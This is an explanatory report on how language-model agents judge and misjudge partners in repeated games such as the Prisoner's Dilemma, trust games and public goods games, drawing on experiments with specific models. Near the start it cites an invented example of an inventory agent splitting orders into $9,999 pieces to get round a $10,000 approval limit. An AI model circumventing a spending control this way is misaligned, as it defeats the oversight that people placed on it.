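# How language-model agents misjudge their partners in mixed-motive games

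## What does it mean for an agent to model its partner?

In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly coincide and partly conflict. For example, two firms negotiating a contract both want a deal, but each wants the larger share of it. What either player gets depends on what the other does, so a player who wants to do well needs some estimate of what the other believes, wants or will do next. That estimate is a partner model. A partner, in this sense, is any other player whose behaviour affects the payoff, whether an ally, a rival or, as usually happens in these games, both.

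Large language models (LLMs) increasingly act as players in such situations, for instance when a company hands a negotiation to one. The concern that artificial agents might misjudge their partners is older than today's models. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda from Oxford and DeepMind, named four capabilities that cooperation needs: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and institutions such as norms and rules. It illustrated understanding with two researchers, Row and Column, who are choosing a problem to work on. Column prefers problem C whatever Row does, but would like company. Row is content with either problem as long as they work together. If Row knows what Column prefers, both choose C and each gets 1 point. If Row does not know, and picks problem D for fear that Column will pick it,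 Row gets 0 and Column 0.5, a loss caused entirely by Row's wrong guess rather than by greed.

Greed can also cause losses, and it is easy to confuse with misjudging a partner. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists the two separately among six ways in which groups of LLM agents fail. Its invented example of "deficient theory of mind" is a retailer whose pricing agent raises prices by 250 per cent on news of a craze, while its inventory agent orders stock for the demand expected at the old prices, so the goods stay in the warehouse. In its example of "mixed motive dynamics", an inventory agent splits its orders into $9,999 pieces to get round a $10,000 approval limit that a cash-flow agent has imposed. This inventory agent has read its partner accurately enough, and the failure comes from its disposition, meaning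 what it is inclined to pursue.

### How a language model plays a game

A language model takes in text and produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To play a game, it needs ordinary computer code around it, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness. The harness writes the prompt, sends it to the model, reads the answer and keeps track of the state of the game.

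In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had language models play ten-round games through text prompts. They turned each game's payoff table into sentences, one for each combination of moves, stating how many points each player would win. They then added a record of the rounds so far and asked which option the model chose. The model answered with a single token, J or F, letters that gave no hint of what a decent player ought to do. The code scored the round, added the result to the record and sent the longer prompt back for the next round. The players were GPT-4, two earlier OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B, all available by 2023.

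Van Duijn and colleagues describe an LLM as a function without memory. It takes a prompt and returns an answer, and its parameters (the numbers fixed by training) do not change. The model therefore learns about its partner only from the prompt, which is called in-context learning, and has to do so again each round from the record.

An agent's model of its partner depends on the record of past moves it can see. Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, ran games of thirty rounds but showed their model only the latest ten. By round 14, a betrayal in round 3 is no longer in the prompt, so the model can't take it into account. Ten rounds of mutual defection also look the same whether the partner always defects, copies the agent's last move, or is punishing a single offence from long ago. An agent that picks the wrong explanation may therefore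 have reasoned correctly from insufficient evidence.

Das and Dube used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before choosing a move. Those steps may include part of any estimate it makes of its partner. Many other experiments require the model to reply with a single letter, so any estimate of the partner can exist only in the network's internal activity.

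### Two games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard mixed-motive game, each player cooperates or defects without seeing the other's choice. Akata and colleagues used the payoffs below, with the agent's points first and the partner's second.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| **Agent defects** | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

Both players prefer 8 points each to 5 points each, so their interests partly coincide. They also conflict, because each player earns the most by defecting while the other cooperates. A best response is the action or strategy with the highest expected payoff given a belief about the partner. In a single round of this game, defecting is the best response whatever a player believes, because it earns 10 points instead of 8 against a cooperator and 5 instead of 0 against a defector.

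In a repeated game, the same players meet round after round, so a strategy can base each move on earlier ones. The most famous such strategy, tit for tat, cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. Dafoe and colleagues point to four properties that make it work. It is nice, because it opens with cooperation; provocable, because it answers defection with defection; forgiving, because it cooperates again as soon as the partner does; and clear, because a partner can easily work out the strategy. Defecting against tit for tat therefore lowers a player's payoff in the next round.

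Whether players know when the game will end affects how an agent's defection should be interpreted. If both players know that round ten is the last, neither can be punished later for defecting in it, so both defect. The same reasoning then applies to round nine, and so on back to the first round. Akata and colleagues told their models that there would be ten rounds. Constant defection by both players is then a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others, so a model that defects throughout may have understood its partner well. Das and Dube's prompt mentioned only a good chance of another round, and under that condition cooperation can be in a player's interest. People respond to this difference. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled laboratory experiments on repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas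 and found that cooperation was more likely when an equilibrium could support it.

The other game that later experiments rely on is the Battle of the Sexes, which some authors now call Bach or Stravinsky. The agent and its partner are a couple who want to spend the evening together, but the agent prefers football and the partner prefers ballet.

| | Partner picks football | Partner picks ballet |
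|---|---|---|
| **Agent picks football** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent picks ballet** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

In this game, an agent needs a belief about its partner even in a single round, because its best response is to match the partner's choice. If the partner picks football with probability *q*, football is worth 10*q* to the agent and ballet 7(1 − *q*), so the agent should pick football when *q* exceeds 7/17, or about 0.41. When the game repeats, people often settle into taking turns, which gives each of them an average of 8.5 points a round. An agent that insists on football against a partner who alternates matches that partner only every other round and averages 5. Because insisting hurts the agent as well as its partner, the game is a useful companion to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting can benefit the defector.

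### Theory of mind

Modelling a partner is an example of what psychologists call theory of mind. Premack and Woodruff (1978), writing about chimpanzees, held that an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because a system of inferences about them lets an individual predict behaviour. The mental states that matter most in games are beliefs, desires and intentions.

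An agent can also model how its partner models others. An order-0 agent ignores its partner's reasoning and may simply extrapolate from past moves. An order-1 agent models its partner as order-0, an order-2 agent models its partner as order-1, and so on. Dafoe and colleagues cite evidence that people can manage at least seven levels, but they warn that more depth does not always help cooperation. In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the argument for defecting works backward from the last round. It reaches the first round only if the players know the game's length, know that the other knows it, and so on for as many levels as there are rounds. Players who reason less deeply may keep cooperating.

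Psychologists commonly test theory of mind with questions about a story character who holds a false belief. An agent playing a game must predict its partner correctly and also use that prediction to choose a good move. Researchers therefore distinguish literal theory of mind, which is accuracy in predicting or reporting what another agent thinks or does, from functional theory of mind, which is success in adapting one's own actions to a particular partner.

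This report uses "belief" in the narrow game-theoretic sense of Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, without making a claim about a language model's inner life. A belief is a probability distribution over the hidden facts of the game, such as the partner's strategy, that contains what an agent needs to choose its best move. It need not take the form of a sentence. Dafoe and colleagues go further and count behaviour as showing understanding even when the prediction is only implicit, as when evolution has shaped a strategy to suit the strategies around it.

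### From observation to belief to action

An agent playing against a partner observes the rules and the record of play, forms a belief about the partner, and picks an action. Sobotka and colleagues identify a possible failure in each of the last two steps. The observation-belief gap is the distance between the truth about the partner and the agent's belief. The belief-action gap is the difference between how well the agent plays and how well it would play if it responded optimally to its own belief.

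An agent can go wrong in two ways when forming beliefs about its partner. It may misread the evidence, for example by miscounting the partner's defections or by taking a retaliation for an unprovoked attack. Or it may read each event correctly but fail to update, keeping its impression from the early rounds despite a run of moves that contradicts it. An agent can also form a belief about its partner and fail to act on it. In Akata and colleagues' Battle of the Sexes games, GPT-4 could predict the moves of a partner that alternated between the two options, but it kept choosing its own favourite.

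A language model might pick a move first and rationalise it afterwards, rather than pass through these stages in order. Das and Dube tested this by interrupting their model's written reasoning after every sentence and asking two multiple-choice questions, one about the partner's type and one about the next move. Over 250 games, the answer about the partner tended to settle earlier. It stopped changing at a median of 29 per cent of the way through the reasoning against a partner who always defected, and at 88 per cent against tit for tat, while the choice of move settled only at 98 per cent. This evidence comes from one small model and concerns timing more than cause, but it suggests that these stages fairly describe at least some play.

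### When the belief decides the move

An example shows how much can depend on the agent's belief about its partner. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, each round is followed by another with probability *d*. The agent cares only about its own total points. It thinks its partner plays tit for tat with probability *p* and otherwise always defects, and it is choosing between those same two strategies. Adding up the expected points gives this table.

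| | Partner plays tit for tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays tit for tat** | 8/(1 − *d*) | 5*d*/(1 − *d*) |
| **Agent always defects** | 10 + 5*d*/(1 − *d*) | 5/(1 − *d*) |
| **Gain from tit for tat** | (5*d* − 2)/(1 − *d*) | −5 |

Against a constant defector, tit for tat loses 5 points in the opening round and nothing afterwards. Against another tit-for-tat player it gives up 2 points at once (8 instead of 10) and then earns 3 more in every later round. The agent should play tit for tat if

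*p* × (5*d* − 2)/(1 − *d*) > 5 × (1 − *p*),

which simplifies to *p* > 5(1 − *d*)/3.

At *d* = 0.9, when the game lasts ten rounds on average, the gain against a tit-for-tat partner is 25 points and the threshold is 1/6, so even an agent that strongly suspects a defector can do better by cooperating first. At *d* = 0.5, with two rounds on average, the gain shrinks to 1 point and the threshold rises to 5/6. At *d* = 0.4 or below, no belief justifies tit for tat. Two equally selfish agents with the same skill at arithmetic can therefore behave differently at *d* = 0.9. If one has *p* = 0.1 and the other has *p* = 0.3, the first defects throughout and the second opens by cooperating. An observer could easily mistake the first for the more selfish agent. Economists compute the same threshold for human players, calling it the "basin of attraction of always defect", and it helps to explain when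 people in experiments cooperate.

The thresholds change if the agent has more than two strategies to choose from, but the best opening move still depends on *p*. For example, an agent could defect in the first round and cooperate from then on only if its partner cooperated in that round. At *d* = 0.9, this probing strategy beats always defecting at any *p* above zero, and it beats tit for tat when *p* is below about 0.49.

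The same example shows the effect of each kind of error. Suppose *d* is still 0.9, the two strategies are the original ones, and the agent starts at *p* = 0.5. Before play, it receives a report that the partner opened an earlier game by defecting. Such reports are wrong one time in ten. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, *p* falls to (0.5 × 0.1)/(0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.1. That is below 1/6, so the agent should always defect. Playing tit for tat would earn it 2 fewer points on average.

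Suppose the agent plays tit for tat anyway. It could make the same moves for any of four reasons. It may have misread the report as saying that the partner cooperated, and so raised *p* to 0.9. It may have read the report correctly but left *p* at 0.5. It may have lowered *p* to 0.1 and then failed to act on it. Or it may have made no mistake, because it is disposed to maximise the joint payoff, and by that measure tit for tat is the better choice at any *p* above zero.

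## How do agents misread partners in repeated dilemmas?

An agent that misjudges its partner is either too suspicious or too trusting. A suspicious agent underestimates the probability that its partner would return its cooperation, and the pair settles into mutual defection. A trusting agent overestimates that probability and keeps cooperating with a partner who takes advantage of it. Repeated dilemmas are well suited to studying both errors because the experimenter can write the partner's strategy and so knows what the agent should have concluded.

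### When a defection justifies suspicion

Some suspicion is sound. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) works out how much a single defection should count in games where moves sometimes go wrong. Let *ε* be the chance that a player who means to cooperate ends up defecting, or the reverse, and let *p* be the probability, before the round, that the partner means to cooperate. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a partner who defected had meant to cooperate is

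*pε* / (*pε* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *ε*)),

which exceeds one half exactly when *p* > 1 − *ε*. If one move in ten goes wrong, an agent should put a defection down to accident only if it was more than 90 per cent sure of its partner beforehand. Noise also spoils the record from which the agent learns *p*, so the condition gets harder to meet than the formula suggests. In self-play, an agent that learned *p* by counting noisy observations still met it after a round of mutual cooperation when 5 or 10 per cent of moves went wrong, but not at 15 per cent.

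Most experiments with language models have no such noise, so a tit-for-tat partner defects only when the agent defected in the previous round. To interpret its partner's defection correctly, the agent has to look at both players' past moves.

### Mistaking a reciprocator for a defector

Chaipat Tirapongprasert, who led the reasoning-trace study with Das and Dube, tested this on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small 2025 model whose beliefs the team read out sentence by sentence. The model played 50 thirty-round games against each of five fixed strategies: always cooperate, always defect, choose at random, tit for tat, and grim trigger, which cooperates until the first defection and then always defects. Each player got 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defected, that player got 5 and the other got 0. The prompt stated a 70 per cent chance of another round.

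Under those rules, steady cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner earns 3/0.3 = 10 points on average, while constant defection earns 5 + 0.7/0.3, or about 7.3. Yet the model's probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73 as the games went on. The average probability it gave to the partner playing tit for tat, which was correct, fell from 0.56 over the first ten rounds to 0.48 over the next ten and 0.43 over the last ten.

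The model's own defections helped produce the evidence that misled it. The model defects in an early round, a partner playing tit for tat copies the move, and the model defects again in response. The ten visible rounds soon hold mostly mutual defection, as they would if the partner always defected.

In 94.6 per cent of the tit-for-tat rounds where the model ended up misidentifying its partner's strategy, it had identified the strategy correctly earlier in its reasoning. Tirapongprasert and colleagues trace one such case in round 10 of a game. From about the 50th sentence to the 67th, the model was almost certain that it faced tit for tat. It then returned to its own defection in round 3, and by sentence 75 it had dropped the correct belief and its probability of defecting was rising. The model also expressed confusion less often as games went on, whether or not its belief was right, so it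 became less likely to re-examine a wrong answer.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues warn that the ten-round window can leave several strategies indistinguishable, which makes the figure of 94.6 per cent a little less damning. A reasoner that considers the candidates one by one will probably favour the right one at some point, even if the record contains no good reason to settle on it.

But an agent in this position can get better evidence by cooperating once and watching whether the partner cooperates in the next round. If the partner always defects, the agent loses 1 point by running this test. If the partner plays tit for tat, the test makes mutual cooperation possible again and earns the agent about 3.6 points more than defecting forever. An agent that considers only these two strategies should therefore run the test whenever it gives tit for tat a probability above roughly 0.22. The model's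 average in the last ten rounds is 0.43, well above that threshold, but this average combines games in which the model had identified its partner's strategy with games in which it had all but ruled that strategy out. In the second group, the model was so confident in its wrong belief that it had no reason to test it.

Reasoning at length made the model play worse against tit for tat. Its probability of choosing the best move, cooperation, fell from 0.713 before it wrote anything to 0.352 after the full reasoning. Its accuracy in identifying the partner barely changed, from 0.493 to 0.514. Misidentification cannot explain the whole drop, because the model identified the partner correctly about half the time but cooperated with a probability of only about a third. Against the other four strategies, reasoning improved both identification and the probability of choosing the best move.

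In round 17 of one game, the model considered tit for tat, then dwelt on the idea that its partner was punishing or exploiting it, and defected. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also applied the Jacobian lens, a technique that estimates from activity inside the network which words the model is poised to produce. The lens detected "exploit" 605 tokens before the word appeared in the written reasoning. Across all the games, it detected words about exploitation that never appeared in the text in 73.9 per cent of rounds. These words may reflect the opportunity to exploit a partner as much as the fear of being exploited, because they were most common against the random player and the unconditional cooperator, the two partners that the model could most easily exploit.

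By contrast, the model judged its partner accurately in the games against the unconditional cooperator. The probability it gave to the right answer rose from 0.65 to 0.98 and then to 1.0, while its probability of defecting rose from 0.60 to 0.98. In one game it cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23. Defecting against a partner who never retaliates earns 5 points a round instead of 3, and the prompt had asked for the action that best served the model's long-run interest. The model cooperated less as its understanding of its partner improved, so its cooperation rate would be a misleading measure of that understanding.

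A simple score can also mislead when the partner plays grim trigger. The model rarely identified this partner, and the model's first defection set off permanent retaliation. Defecting was the best response from then on, so the model's probability of choosing the optimal move was 0.879 despite the one early mistake that mattered.

### More memory, less cooperation

If a ten-round window hides how a feud began, a longer record ought to help. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, found that it often does the opposite. They had seven open models, released between 2023 and 2025, play copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds, with a 99 per cent chance of another round each time. The visible history ranged from nothing to the last 80 rounds. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma there were three other games:

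- a public goods game, in which three players each decide whether to pay into a pool that benefits all of them;
- the traveller's dilemma, in which each player gains by claiming slightly less than the other, though both do best if both claim the maximum;
- a trust game, in which mutual trust pays 10 points each and mutual distrust 4.

In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the history grew. The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves in a few of them.

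| Model and game | 2 rounds visible | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 92.1 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 92.7 | 57.6 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 50.8 | 32.8 | 6.9 |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 37.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |

The count of 18 includes both collapses and small slips, such as Mistral-7B's in the trust game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral-7B were affected, and the other five models almost always cooperated at every history length of one round or more. The weakness also depends on the game, since GPT-OSS-120B was perfectly stable in one and collapsed in another.

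Liu and colleagues tested whether the length of the prompt or its content had caused cooperation to collapse in the trust game. They kept 80 rounds on display but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation rose from 6.9 to 97.4 per cent, Llama-4-Scout-17B's from 2.2 to 87.9 and Gemma-3-12B's from 9.5 to 84.0. GPT-OSS-20B recovered only to 36.3 per cent, and Mistral-7B rose from 34.8 to 45.4. Restoring half of the real history removed most of the gain. Length alone therefore cannot explain the collapse. However, the test does not show that the models were reasoning about their partner, because they could have been continuing the pattern of cooperative rounds.

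The partners in these games really were defecting, so an agent that expected another defection was right about the next round, but it could still misread the reason. By round 256 of a trust game, Gemma-3-12B had decided to keep mirroring its partner's defections, and wrote that "no change in strategy is warranted given the opponent's unwavering behavior." The partner was another copy of Gemma-3-12B with the same instructions, and may well have been mirroring too. If so, this is another case of an agent mistaking a reciprocator for a constant defector, here after 80 rounds of evidence.

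Games between agents with different memories partly support this. In a three-player public goods game, a copy of GPT-OSS-20B with a two-round memory cooperated 37.7 per cent of the time, while its two partners, with 80-round memories, cooperated 5.0 per cent of the time. Mistral-7B showed a similar gap in that game, but Llama-4-Scout-17B and Llama-3.3-70B showed almost none. All five models tested showed a gap in the trust game, but its two roles have different payoffs and the first player always had the short memory, so the role may explain some of the difference.

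### Distrust or lost foresight?

Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to weaker forward-looking intent and say in their abstract that rising paranoia is not the cause. They also report in a caption that the "paranoia ratio" increases with history. Both can be true because the ratio can rise when cooperative words become rarer. It divides the number of defensive words in the models' reasoning, such as "betray" and "risk", by the number of defensive and cooperative words together. In GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, defensive words fell from 14.4 per thousand with two visible rounds to 12.9 with 80, but cooperative words fell much more, from 35.6 to 15.3, so the ratio rose from 0.29 to 0.49.

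This does not rule out distrust. Gemma-3-12B's remark about unwavering behaviour contains no word from the defensive list, but it is still a statement that the partner will not cooperate. An agent that already believes this has no need to keep writing about betrayal.

The measure of foresight has a related defect. Liu and colleagues divided the number of forward-looking terms, such as "future" and "reputation", by the total number of forward-looking and "history-following" terms. With 80 rounds visible, the ratio averaged 0.504 in the settings where cooperation held up and 0.340 in those where it declined. But the history-following list includes "betray", "suspicious", "cannot trust" and "likely to defect", so a model that expressed more distrust would score lower even if it used forward-looking terms as often as before.

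The fine-tuning test comes closer to a causal experiment. Liu and colleagues trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for Mistral-7B on 1,751 passages of reasoning from the public goods game that a judge model had rated as strongly forward-looking. With 80 rounds visible, cooperation in that game then rose from 50.3 to 99.9 per cent. It also rose in three games that were not part of the training: from 85.3 to 100 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, from 34.8 to 100 in the trust game and from 16.6 to 95.9 in the traveller's dilemma.

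The transfer is impressive, but it has more than one explanation. Liu and colleagues selected passages by their style of reasoning, regardless of the final move, but 98 per cent of the passages in that style ended in cooperation. Mistral-7B may therefore have learned to look ahead, or simply to cooperate. The tuned model played against copies of itself, and two unconditional cooperators would always score 100 per cent. Training another adapter on cooperative passages without the forward-looking language would have helped to separate the two explanations, as would testing the tuned model against a partner who defects.

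Removing the written reasoning also changed behaviour. With 80 rounds visible in the trust game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time when it gave only its move, and 6.9 per cent of the time when it reasoned first. This is the largest such gap in the study, from a comparison that selects the worst game for each model. Gemma-3-12B did better with reasoning in the trust game, averaging 6.32 points a round compared with 4.07 without it, which is barely more than mutual distrust yields. Reasoning over a long record can entrench a model's distrust of its partner, as it did for DeepSeek's model against tit for tat, but it can also move a model away from a poor default strategy.

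This evidence does not establish either explanation. It is safer to conclude only that what the record contains and how a model reasons about it both affect cooperation. A direct test could ask each model, with its 80 rounds in view, how the partner would respond to a cooperative move. A model that had lost its foresight might still answer correctly, but one with a false belief about its partner would not. Unforgiving play, such as GPT-4's refusal to forgive a single defection in the experiments of Akata and colleagues, does not show which explanation is right. Probes of the network's internal state may help, and Sobotka and colleagues used them to find that belief updating drifts over long games.

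### Trust that the record does not support

A long record can also produce the opposite error. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2 70B play hundred-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against a partner that always defected. Within five to ten rounds, the model correctly switched to defecting. When the prompt contained the full history, its cooperation soon began to rise again, and after round 50 it cooperated all the time. When the prompt showed only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. The size of the window did not change how Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 behaved.

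Fontana and colleagues had checked that the models could answer questions about the rules and the record of play, and accuracy was between 80 and 100 per cent on most questions. They suggest that Llama 2 preferred positive options and had difficulty drawing practical conclusions from a long prompt. These are old models, and the result matters mainly because it contrasts with the memory curse. A longer history pushed GPT-OSS-20B towards defection but Llama 2 towards cooperation.

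A model's initial expectations, whether trusting or distrustful, can persist despite contrary evidence. *Social Priors* (2026) compared models trained on prosocial descriptions of AI users with models trained on antisocial ones. Each model had $10 and chose how much to send to another player, who could then send some money back. After a record of three exploitative exchanges, both kinds of model sent nothing. After a record of ten, the prosocial models sent $4.3 on average and the antisocial models sent almost nothing, so the longer record of exploitation had somehow restored some of the prosocial models' trust.

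The antisocial models made the reverse mistake. After ten exchanges in which the partner had reciprocated, they sent $7.3 to a partner described as a person but only $3.7 to one described as a user of an AI assistant. The partner had behaved equally well in both cases, so the label alone caused the difference. The prosocial models sent about $8.6 to each.

### Cooperation that does not depend on the partner

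An agent may also cooperate without forming any useful belief about its partner, which is hard to detect from ordinary scores. Two tit-for-tat players, two grim triggers and two unconditional cooperators all cooperate in every round, so telling these strategies apart requires a different partner. With the payoffs from the DeepSeek experiment, an unconditional cooperator earns 3 points a round with any of these partners but 0 against a constant defector. An agent with a working partner model would defect against the constant defector and earn 1.

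One way to test whether an agent models its partner is to vary how long the partner stays. Cooperation can bring later gains only if the partner is there for the next round. In the human data used in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026), participants cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent when partners changed.

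Gao and Raffo ran five small open models through similar hundred-round games, with either a fixed partner or changing ones. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round under both conditions. Gemma 7B's cooperation rate was 93 per cent with a fixed partner and 88 per cent with changing ones, while Falcon 7B's stayed above 87 per cent in both. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi Mini cooperated more with changing partners, and Phi Mini's rate rose from 28 to 50 per cent.

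The comparison is less controlled than the one between human groups, because in the changing-partner condition the model also lost its history of the partner's moves and the other player had no memory. Each model seems to have played only one run per condition, which makes Phi Mini's rise hard to interpret. Even so, Qwen's 300 points in the changing-partner condition mean that the other player cooperated in all 100 rounds. Because that player had no memory, Qwen could have earned 400 by always defecting. Its total was still far above the human average of 157, even though its play did not depend on whom it was facing.

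*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) varies the partner's strategy instead. It measures the difference between an agent's cooperation rate with generous partners and its rate with extortionate ones, who cooperate just often enough to keep the agent cooperating while taking the larger share. Instruction-tuned models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, often kept cooperating after being exploited, which Jung and colleagues call "passive compliance". A score near zero doesn't necessarily mean that an agent has misread its partner. Extortionate strategies are built so that cooperating remains the other player's most profitable reply, so an agent that recognizes the extortion and cares only about its own points might also comply.

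Small reasoning models such as Qwen3-8B tended to favour immediate payoffs. A brief reminder to maximise the total over all rounds made several of them more willing to reciprocate. The reminder contained no information about the partner, so at least part of their failure came from short-sighted planning.

Larger and newer models also have strong defaults, and these differ widely. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models and found cooperation rates from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. In the last round of a ten-round game, defecting yields a higher payoff whatever the agent believes about its partner, yet Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate stayed above 54 per cent through round nine and fell to zero in round ten. GPT-5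 Nano's stayed below 2.7 per cent in every round. Habitual defection, like habitual cooperation, can hide the fact that an agent has no model of its partner, and it is easier to mistake for shrewdness.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of such defaults. Six players start with 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, everyone loses their remaining savings with probability *p*. If everyone pays the fair share of 2 units every round, the group reaches the target and each player is certain to keep 20 units. If nobody pays, each player keeps 40(1 − *p*) units on average. Reaching the target is therefore better for the group than paying nothing only when *p* is above one half.

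Five production models played this game: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. In groups of copies of one model, all but Grok paid roughly the fair share at every positive level of risk. All but GPT-5.6 Luna also paid at zero risk, where a payment helps nobody. When the prompt stated that only the player's own cash mattered, zero-risk payments fell from 20.9 units to 0.3 for Claude and from 20.0 to 1.4 for Gemini, but barely changed for Grok. Claude's and Gemini's wasted payments therefore had more to do with the prompt not stating a goal than with a false belief.

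Huynh and colleagues next had each model play with five scripted partners. The models played optimally in 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 the optimal play happened to be the fair share. An agent that does not know its partners are scripted may have good reason to contribute early on, while it learns how they behave, but it has no such reason once the outcome is settled. With partners who never contributed, Qwen3-235B put in an average of 12.1 more units after the target had become unreachable, and Grok put in 11.1. Claude and Gemini stopped almost completely. The prompt did not show the running total, so arithmetic errors may explain some of the wasted contributions.

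The models adjusted to what their partners did, but by simple rules. For every model except Grok, the type of partner explained between 69 and 92 per cent of the variation in payments across games with fixed-amount partners. Risk and its interaction with partner type explained at most 5 per cent, whereas risk alone would explain half of the variation for a player who always chose the best response. The models did not always adjust in a sensible direction. For example, Qwen paid about 30 units when its partners gave nothing and about 20 when they gave the maximum.

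Agents that always succeed in self-play can fail in mixed groups. Six copies of Gemini reached the target in every game, nearly always by paying exactly 2 units each per round. When one copy of Qwen replaced a Gemini, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen typically pays its share for nine rounds and then nothing in the last, which leaves the pool 2 units short. Gemini could not predict this from the first nine rounds alone, but an agent with some idea of how players behave in final rounds could insure against it by paying 2 extra units. The agent would then be sure of keeping 18 units instead of risking 20, which is worthwhile if the chance of a dropout multiplied by *p* exceeds 0.1. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 made up for Qwen's missing payment without having to predict it, because Claude habitually pays slightly more than its share.

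## Can an agent predict its partner correctly and still respond badly?

An agent may predict its partner's next move correctly and then choose its own move as if it had not made the prediction. Most theory-of-mind tests cannot detect this failure because they only measure prediction. In the Sally-Anne test, for example, one doll hides a marble, another doll moves it, and a child says where the first doll will look for it.

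In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue that tests of predicting another's behavior suit people better than language models. We can expect a person who knows where Sally will look to use that knowledge when playing a game with her. A language model may answer two questions about the same situation in unrelated ways, so a right answer to one is weak evidence that it will answer the other correctly.

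### Measuring prediction and response separately

Suppose an agent plays *n* rounds with a partner. Let *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ be the partner's moves and *â*₁, …, *â*ₙ the moves that the agent predicted. Riemer and colleagues measure literal theory of mind by

literal loss = *D*(*φ*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ), *φ*(*â*₁, …, *â*ₙ)).

Here *φ* converts a series of moves into what is being tested, such as the partner's intentions or beliefs, and *D* is the distance between the two results. In the experiments, *φ* leaves the moves unchanged and *D* is the percentage of wrong predictions.

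Functional theory of mind is a matter of points. Let *r*ₜ be the agent's payoff in round *t*, and let *b*ₜ be the payoff in that round of a player who responds to this partner as well as possible over the whole game. Then

functional regret = (*b*₁ − *r*₁) + (*b*₂ − *r*₂) + … + (*b*ₙ − *r*ₙ).

An agent can have zero regret without any explicit model of its partner. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they care whether an agent solves the problem, not how. But an agent with a fixed habit then has zero regret whenever that habit is the best response to its partner. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) has a stricter definition, which requires an agent's behaviour to be consistent with holding models of others, updating them from what it observes, and using them to decide.

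Riemer and colleagues calculate the regret of an imaginary player who, in each round, plays the best reply in the payoff table to the model's prediction. If this player's regret is low and the model's is high, the model predicted well enough but responded badly to its predictions. The difference between the two regrets is the belief-action gap, provided that the model's stated predictions are its beliefs.

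### A partner who never changes its move

The first test was 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner who played the same move every time. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The best response earns 1 point a round, which is 1 point more than random play earns on average.

Llama-2 70B Chat, an open model from 2023, correctly predicted 92.1 per cent of its partner's moves but scored close to what random play would. It averaged 0.857 points a round less than it would have by winning every round. If it had acted on its predictions, the shortfall would have been 0.119 points. The other 7.9 per cent of rounds would have ended in a tie or a defeat, which are 1 and 2 points worse than a win, or 1.5 on average. Riemer and colleagues also ran a simple tabular learner, which keeps a table of what each move has earned and tries untested moves early on. Its shortfall was 0.083 points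 a round, although it started without the payoff rules.

The version of Llama-2 70B without chat training predicted its partner even more accurately, at 96.8 per cent, but lost 0.971 points a round. Riemer and colleagues suggest that chat training weakens prediction and improves decisions, but the confidence intervals for the two losses overlap. Mixtral 8x7B, the best player among these early models, lost 0.542 points a round.

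Riemer and colleagues argue that an agent has to deal with the partner it actually has, whereas equilibrium play protects against the worst possible partner. Random play is the Nash equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, and no opponent can beat it on average, so these models could be defended as cautious. But caution is a poor reason to give up a point a round once the partner has made the same move dozens of times.

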